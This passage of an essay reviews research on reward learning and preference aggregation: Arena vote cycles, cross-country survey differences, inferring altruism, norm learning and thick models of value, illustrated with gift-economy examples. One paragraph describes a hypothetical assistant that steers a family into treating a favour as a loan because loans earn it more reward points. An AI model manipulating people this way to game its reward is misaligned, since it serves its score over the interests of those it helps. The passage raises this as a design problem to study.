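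Xing found a cyclic pattern in Arena votes that was too large to be sampling noise, so no single set of scores can reproduce the votes. Xing attributes such patterns to differences in how easily people notice what matters, but pooling votes from different people and questions could also produce these patterns.

The pattern seems to matter little for prediction. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. More flexible methods, including one that allows cycles, improved predictions of new votes by at most about 0.02% and did worse on pairs of models that were not in their training data.

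Bakshi and colleagues found a clearer failure in votes between closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, though their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as the scores predicted. The researchers suggest that voters judge near-copies on the few details that differ. The pattern contradicts the assumption that β is the same for every pair, but correcting for it barely changed the ranking of the models.

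These results may not carry over to reward models, because an Arena score describes a chatbot's performance across many questions, while a reward model scores one answer to one question. Bakshi and colleagues leave open whether reward models have the same problem. In an older set of human judgments of summaries, judgments between two summaries by the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as expected, but the effect did not appear in the training portion by itself.

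*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models more directly by combining the usual score with a part that can represent cyclic preferences. This gave small improvements on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer, such as 1.23% with one small language model.

Neither result shows how often an individual rater's choices form a cycle, and some other tests of cycles don't either. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructed its cycles by switching the criterion between pairs, for example from honesty to helpfulness. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found intransitive choices in 10.8% of cases, but its evaluator was a language model. So a single score looks like a good approximation to pooled judgments for ordinary chatbot questions.

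The evidence is weaker for questions about family and friends, partly because some datasets leave them out. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but its definition of a suitable question excludes requests for personal advice, such as whether to lend money to a cousin.

### Differences between countries

Pooling does less harm if people in different countries judge alike. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) used 180 survey questions answered by people in 15 countries. The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is modest, but the figure leaves out disagreement within each country, and survey opinions are only a rough guide to how people would rate a chatbot's advice.

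The PRISM dataset is closer to what a reward model learns from. It contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, collected partly to study multicultural alignment. Bakshi and colleagues used ratings from 1,396 of its participants but compared related models rather than countries.

A developer could instead give a finished chatbot a survey and see which country's answers it matches. Khan and colleagues tried this with five leading chatbots of the time and found the results unstable. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than 0.114. Prompting the chatbots to answer as people from a given country didn't make them reliable either. Their answers differed more from real people's answers than people's answers differed between countries.

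Khan and colleagues also examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o ranked the countries only when it was forced to choose between them; when "no preference" was added as an option, it chose that for every pair. Human raters might behave differently, but developers can't find out unless they let raters decline to choose.

This instability makes surveys of chatbots poor evidence about whose values went into their training. Khan and colleagues tested only chatbots, so their results don't show that reward models are unstable. Newer chatbots may be more stable.

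### What a language model can learn from the prompt

In *Anthropology for AI*, Schmer-Galunder (2025) argues that reward functions strip behaviour of the context that gives it meaning. For instance, a system that treats a gift as a transfer of goods misses the bonds and obligations the gift creates. This criticism fits a learner that records only baskets of fish, but it applies less well to a reward model built on a language model. Such a model takes in the question as well as the answer, so its score can depend on the relationship the user describes.

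The difference could be large. The designer of a village learner has to decide in advance which debts to record, but a chatbot user can write, "My neighbour gave me fish last week, and people here think it rude to repay a gift at once." The reward model can then give a higher score to advice to wait, even if nobody built a feature for the custom.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found some evidence that reward models use context in this way. Their first models, trained on judgments of helpfulness and harm together, could infer from the prompt which criterion the raters had used. The models scored answers to dangerous requests by harm and answers to ordinary requests by helpfulness. To study hidden context, the researchers had to hide the criterion by having the language model GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons by the opposite one.

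Training on ethnography may also change how a model describes gift economies. In *Economic Anthropology in the Era of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Sheldon and Kumar (2024) trained a language model on anthropological texts, with special weight on studies of the Kula. Its answers about climate change and development emphasized how adaptable non-market economies are, while those of an otherwise similar model stressed their fragility. But they gave no accuracy scores, and neither model was a reward model. A model can also learn to describe gift economies favorably without learning who owes what to whom.

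A prompt may leave out relevant facts because people seldom explain customs that everyone around them knows. A Maasai herder may ask how to answer a request for a cow without mentioning that it came from an osotua partner. The chatbot might then treat the request as an ordinary loan and recommend agreeing on a repayment, which osotua forbids.

The prompt also describes the user's situation but not the rater's values. If raters favour lending to a cousin in 80% of comparisons, the score is the same whether every rater favours lending 80% of the time or four-fifths always favour it and the rest never do. In the second case, the raters disagree about family duty, and the score doesn't show it. If the raters didn't know the custom the user was asking about, the score will reflect their guesses.

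RewardBench 2 measures accuracy on general chatbot questions, which doesn't establish that a reward model handles favours and obligations correctly. To test this, researchers could keep two pieces of advice fixed and change one fact in the prompt, such as whether the other person is a cousin or a shopkeeper, or whether a neighbour helped last year or refused. They could then compare the change in the model's scores with the change in the choices of people who live by the relevant custom. Some prompts should describe invented customs. If the scores follow those too, the model is using the rule in the prompt rather than what it already associates with words like "cousin".

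## Can reward learning be extended to reciprocity and social rules?

A reward learner can represent a debt or a duty to kin once a designer builds it into the model. Several research groups want learners that depend less on the designer. Some keep a reward function and add a term for other people's welfare. Others want the learner to infer a community's rules. Still others argue that an AI system should follow the standards of its social role instead of anyone's inferred reward.

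### A weight on other people's welfare

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that a person's reward has two parts:

reward = own reward + λ × (average own reward of the others in the group)

A person's own reward is what they would want if nobody else mattered to them. The altruism level λ is 0 for a selfish person, positive for a kind one and negative for a spiteful one. With a single partner and λ at 1, the person cares about the partner as much as about themselves. The learner has to infer both the person's own reward and λ from their behaviour.

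Reward learning can't reliably separate a person's own reward for helping from λ, the weight they put on their partner's reward, using choices that involve only one partner. In an invented example, a carpenter can spend an hour mending a fisher's boat, which is worth 4 utils to the fisher. The carpenter does so 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of about 1. With β at 1, the carpenter may enjoy the work, with an own reward of 1 and λ at 0. But an own reward of −1 with λ at 0.5 gives the same log-odds, and so does −3 with λ at 1.

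Now suppose the carpenter also works with a farmer, for whom an hour's repairs are worth only 1 util, and agrees 38% of the time, which makes the log-odds −0.5. The learner has two equations:

own reward + 4λ = 1

own reward + λ = −0.5

Only λ = 0.5 and an own reward of −1 satisfy both. The learner also has to find out what the repairs are worth to the fisher and the farmer, so it needs to see them in different groups too. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove more generally that if the learner sees everyone in two groups that differ enough, it can identify each altruism level exactly and each own reward up to a constant. The proof assumes that data is unlimited and that people respond to how the others behave by following the Boltzmann rule with a known β.

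They tested the idea on simulated people in random three-player games. The table shows the error in the inferred altruism levels, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Every method received the same total amount of data.

| Method | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| New method that allows departures from the Boltzmann rule | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| New method that assumes the Boltzmann rule | 0.040 | 0.059 |
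| Existing method, MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| Existing method, MAAIRL | – | 3.313 |

Data from several groups made a large difference to the first method but a small one to the second. The second method had an advantage because the simulated people followed the rule it assumes. It was less reliable in games with four players.

An experiment in a simulated kitchen shows why the distinction matters for a robot. Three slightly spiteful chefs worked in pairs, and then an AI partner with adjustable altruism replaced one of them. When the learner had seen all three pairs, raising the AI's altruism helped the remaining chef almost as much as if the AI had known the chefs' true rewards. When MAMQL had learned from one pair, raising the AI's altruism did not help the chef and sometimes did harm, because MAMQL had misjudged what the chef wanted.

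### One weight for everyone

The model gives each person the same λ towards everybody, but in Sahlins's scheme people treat close kin and strangers very differently. This difference can make the learner's inferences badly wrong, because partners who gain different amounts may also have different relationships with the giver.

Suppose the fisher is the carpenter's brother and the farmer is a stranger. The carpenter's own reward is still −1, and the carpenter puts a weight of 0.5 on the brother's gain and none on the stranger's. The log-odds of agreeing are then 1 for the brother and −1 for the stranger. A learner that assumes the same weight for everyone infers a λ of 0.67 and an own reward of −1.67, which fits both partners perfectly. It then predicts that the carpenter will agree 73% of the time for a second stranger who would gain 4 utils from the repairs, when the true figure is 27%.

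Villin and Dimitrakakis say the assumption can be relaxed. In this example, giving each partner a separate weight leaves three unknowns and only two observations, so the learner would also have to observe the carpenter with the brother on a day when the repairs mattered less.

The model also assumes that people know one another's own rewards, which Villin and Dimitrakakis consider reasonable among people who are familiar with each other. But these people are also the most likely to have special ties, and so to give some people's rewards more weight than others'. Strangers may give each other equal weight, but they don't know what the others want. The assumptions of equal weight and known rewards therefore seldom suit the same setting.

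λ also does not depend on what the other person did last time. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave that kind of altruism to later work. Their current model can describe a kind neighbour but not one who is returning a favour.

One way to make rewards depend on past events is to use a reward machine, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend for wants that extend over time. A reward machine is a small set of stages, each with its own rewards, and certain events move the person from one stage to another. The woman who received a basket of fish would need only two stages, "settled" and "owing". A gift from the neighbour moves her to "owing", where keeping her own basket carries a penalty that represents shame, and a return gift moves her back to "settled".

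Using one copy of a state machine for each neighbour handles ordinary reciprocity and keeps a reward function, but somebody still has to choose the machine's stages. The same machine would be wrong for osotua, where a gift creates no debt.

### Learning from two groups of Americans

The work on altruism levels used only simulated people, but *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected data from 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played a cooking game beside a computer-controlled chef. Both chefs earned points by making onion soup, but the computer's chef had to walk further for onions. The player could leave an onion on a counter between the two kitchens, which left less time for making soup.

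In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant only in that round. It was also less than half the standard deviation within either group, so knowing a player's group would not help much in predicting how much that player shared.

Oliveira and colleagues used IRL to fit a separate reward function to each group. The Latino group's function gave a higher value to having an onion on the shared counter. The researchers then calculated how rewarding sharing was, relative to cooking, under each function in six new kitchen layouts. Sharing was relatively more rewarding under the Latino group's function in all six. No people played in the new layouts, so this comparison of the two functions does not show whether either one predicts behaviour there.

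The experiment's clearest evidence of reciprocity came in the third round. In the second round, players moved to the harder kitchen, and a randomly chosen half of them received onions from the computer's chef. Back in the easier kitchen for the third round, those who had received help shared about twice as many onions per soup as before, while the others hardly changed how much they shared.

The learned rewards cannot capture this increase. The researchers trained them only on the first round, before anyone had received help. The inputs described the player's position and direction and the onions' locations, but not whether the player had received help earlier or whether the other chef had just called for it. A learner with these inputs would predict the same sharing in the third round as in the first.

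Adding an entry for "received help last round" and training on all three rounds could fix the fit, but it would leave open why the players shared more. They may have been repaying the other chef, or they may have learned in the second round that sharing was expected. A fourth round, with a new partner who had never helped them, would show which reward the learner should use. Players who were repaying should go back to sharing less, while players who had learned that sharing was expected should not.

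### Weights on named values

Another approach gives the reward function several parts, one for each value people might care about. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first learns what each value means in a given setting and then how much weight a person puts on it.

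In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer one by motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for saving time and −2.0 for saving fuel, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who weights time twice as heavily as fuel rates the city route at 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway at 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4, so they take the motorway.

In a test with simulated drivers on a map of Shanghai, the learner reproduced the drivers' route choices exactly but sometimes inferred the wrong weights for time, fuel and comfort. One driver put 67% of the weight on time, 33% on comfort and none on fuel. The learner gave fuel 15% and time only 45%, because roads that save time usually save fuel as well. If the city opened an equally comfortable road that saved 1 unit of time and used 4 more units of fuel, the driver would take it, but the learner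 would predict the old road. A learner would have the same trouble in a village where close kin live next door, since it couldn't distinguish a duty to kin from the convenience of helping whoever is nearby.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups. Its program sorts people into clusters and learns one set of weights for each. When a society's members disagree, this suits them better than a single average does, and it doesn't need labels such as "Latino" in advance. In a simulated society of 15 firefighters who differed in how they balanced saving lives against good professional practice, the clusters' weights matched 97% of the individuals' held-out comparisons. In a driving task with 28 simulated people, they matched 91%.

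An earlier version, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons, matched 92% in the firefighter task, but programs that acted on its rewards performed very badly because the rewards were wrong about behaviour unlike that in the comparisons. The newer version avoids most of this problem by asking people about what the program would currently do. A designer of a household robot could likewise ask the family about the gifts the robot plans to give before it gives them.

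Both papers assume that people roughly agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. The paper on individual agents acknowledges that this assumption can fail, because "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. Among the Maasai, fairness would mean making an equal return for an esile loan but helping according to need in osotua. A learner that defined fairness as an equal return would infer that an osotua partner who keeps giving cares little about fairness.

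The method also can't represent an owner who refuses to weigh cattle against food, because it adds up weighted scores. It accounts for social rules only through their consequences, such as the chance that somebody notices and punishes a violation, so it leaves out people who would follow a rule even when nobody is watching.

### Inferring a shared rule

A learner could instead treat rules as a separate part of its model. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes norm-augmented Markov games, a framework meant to let programs learn norms quickly from a few demonstrations. The learner looks for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain.

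In an invented example, a newcomer to a village notices that nobody fishes in one bay. Each fisher has a 95% chance of avoiding the bay if there is a rule against fishing there, and a 50% chance of avoiding it for private reasons if there isn't. The newcomer initially assigns a 1% probability to a rule. After ten fishers avoid the bay, the odds of a rule have risen by a factor of (0.95 / 0.5)¹⁰, or about 613, and its probability is 86%. One fisher's behaviour would have been very weak evidence, but ten people are unlikely to share the same private reason.

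A newcomer who sees people avoid fishing in a bay can't tell from that alone whether they are following a rule or avoiding sharks. The newcomer needs to see what happens when someone does fish there. Neighbours would warn a fisher about sharks and might scold one who broke a rule. Edelman and colleagues also want to distinguish norms from mere trends, and suggest checking whether a community accepts the practice as binding.

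A formalist could reply that this is still utility maximization. The designer can subtract a penalty for fishing in the bay while it is closed, and the Boltzmann rule will then give the same predictions as a model with an explicit rule against it. This objection is largely right when the goal is to predict what people do. A penalty may even predict better than a strict rule, since a hungry fisher will sometimes break the rule.

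A shared rule still helps when data are scarce. If the village reopens the bay, a learner that has stored one rule can delete it and immediately predict that about half the fishers will use the bay. If the learner has instead fitted a separate reward function for each of the ten fishers, each assigning a low reward to the bay, it will predict that every fisher stays away until it observes that fisher return. A designer can rewrite the rule as a penalty and keep this advantage, but only by making the penalty common to everyone and tying it to the ban, which builds the rule into the reward function.

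The difference between a rule and a penalty matters more when a robot acts on what it has learned. If the penalty for breaking the rule is 3 utils, a robot that fishes for a family will enter the closed bay whenever the extra catch is worth more than 3. Parents in Haifa may have reasoned similarly if they treated the fine as a price. With an enormous penalty or a strict rule, the robot would refuse to enter the bay even to rescue someone, so the designer needs to know the exceptions in either case.

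### Gaps in the instructions

Communities seldom write down every exception to their rules. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare a reward function to an employment contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not cover every situation that might arise. A worker whose contract mentions only carrying boxes across a room will still walk around a vase in the way, because the worker knows what the employer, and if necessary a court, would expect. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

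Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI systems should learn to fill such gaps from the norms of the surrounding community. A robot told to "give the neighbour something for the fish" would need to know whether cash is an insult and whether a gift on the same day would seem like an attempt to end the friendship. Their paper offers an analogy and a research direction rather than a working system, so it provides no evidence about how well a machine could learn these norms.

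In principle, a long enough reward function could cover the vase, the cash and the timing, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that nobody can write it in advance. A learner that worked out the missing terms could still store them as rewards. Their argument is therefore about where a learner should look for information, and is compatible with keeping a utility function.

### Standards for a role

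Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should aim to follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On this view, an assistant that helps with a loan between cousins would do what both could accept from a good assistant, rather than try to maximize either cousin's inferred reward. It might keep confidences, for example, and refuse to deceive one cousin for the other.

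The obvious way to turn this into a reward function is to give the system a different reward for each role or context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system that adds up its rewards across contexts gains by steering people towards those where rewards are easier to earn. Suppose a household assistant can earn 5 points for arranging a loan and 3 for arranging a gift. When a cousin asks for money, the assistant scores higher by persuading the family to treat the request as a loan. Because its designer scored both roles on one scale, the assistant has an incentive to turn favours into transactions.

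To avoid this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the system preferences within each context but none between contexts. The assistant would rank ways of arranging a gift, and ways of arranging a loan, without ranking gifts against loans. No single utility function can represent such incomplete preferences, so in this case rewriting a standard as an overall reward changes what the system does. But they say that it is unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale, and that carefully balancing rewards across contexts might also work.

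The proposal specifies how an assistant should behave but doesn't predict whether a villager will share tomorrow's catch. An assistant that follows a role still has to predict what people will do to help them, and it may well use a reward function for that.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems and institutions need "thick" models of value, a term they take partly from anthropology's "thick description". A thin model records only that someone prefers A to B, while a thick model also records reasons and social meanings, and restricts what can count as a value or a norm. For example, a person who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to pressure, and a list of their choices would look the same either way.

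They make a similar point about customs such as applause. Clapping shows appreciation in settings where custom gives it that meaning. A utility function can include a reward for clapping, but it doesn't record what the clapping means. Custom gives gifts meaning too. If the woman who owes a basket of fish left it anonymously on her neighbour's doorstep, he would have the fish, but perhaps nobody would consider him repaid. A learner that tracked only baskets would count the debt as settled.

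The best-developed example in *Full-Stack Alignment* is Moral Graph Elicitation, an interview method by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model asks people how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and then what they would pay attention to in choosing an answer. People who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" came to mention things like the chance to talk to trusted mentors. Participants also judge which of two values it would be wiser to follow in a given situation, and the program combines their judgments into a graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

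That is encouraging evidence that people would accept the method, but it does not show that the graph predicts anyone's choices, or that people act on the values they describe to an interviewer. In the Philippine fishing village, what people said about sharing differed from the records. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

Their strongest claim is that an individual's preferences cannot represent some social reasoning. One of their examples is universalizing, in which people ask what would happen if everybody reasoned as they do. Suppose twenty families fish in a lake, and one of them considers buying a finer net. One finer net would do no harm, but twenty would empty the lake. A fisher who universalizes will buy the net if no other family wants one, but will refrain if the others want one too, even if they are certain not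 to buy it.

A reward function that depends only on the fisher's catch and the state of the lake predicts a purchase in both cases, because the consequences are the same. A designer could fit the behaviour by adding a penalty that grows with the number of families who would like a finer net, so the example doesn't rule out a utility function. But a designer would be unlikely to think of including other people's unfulfilled wishes without already knowing how the fisher reasons.
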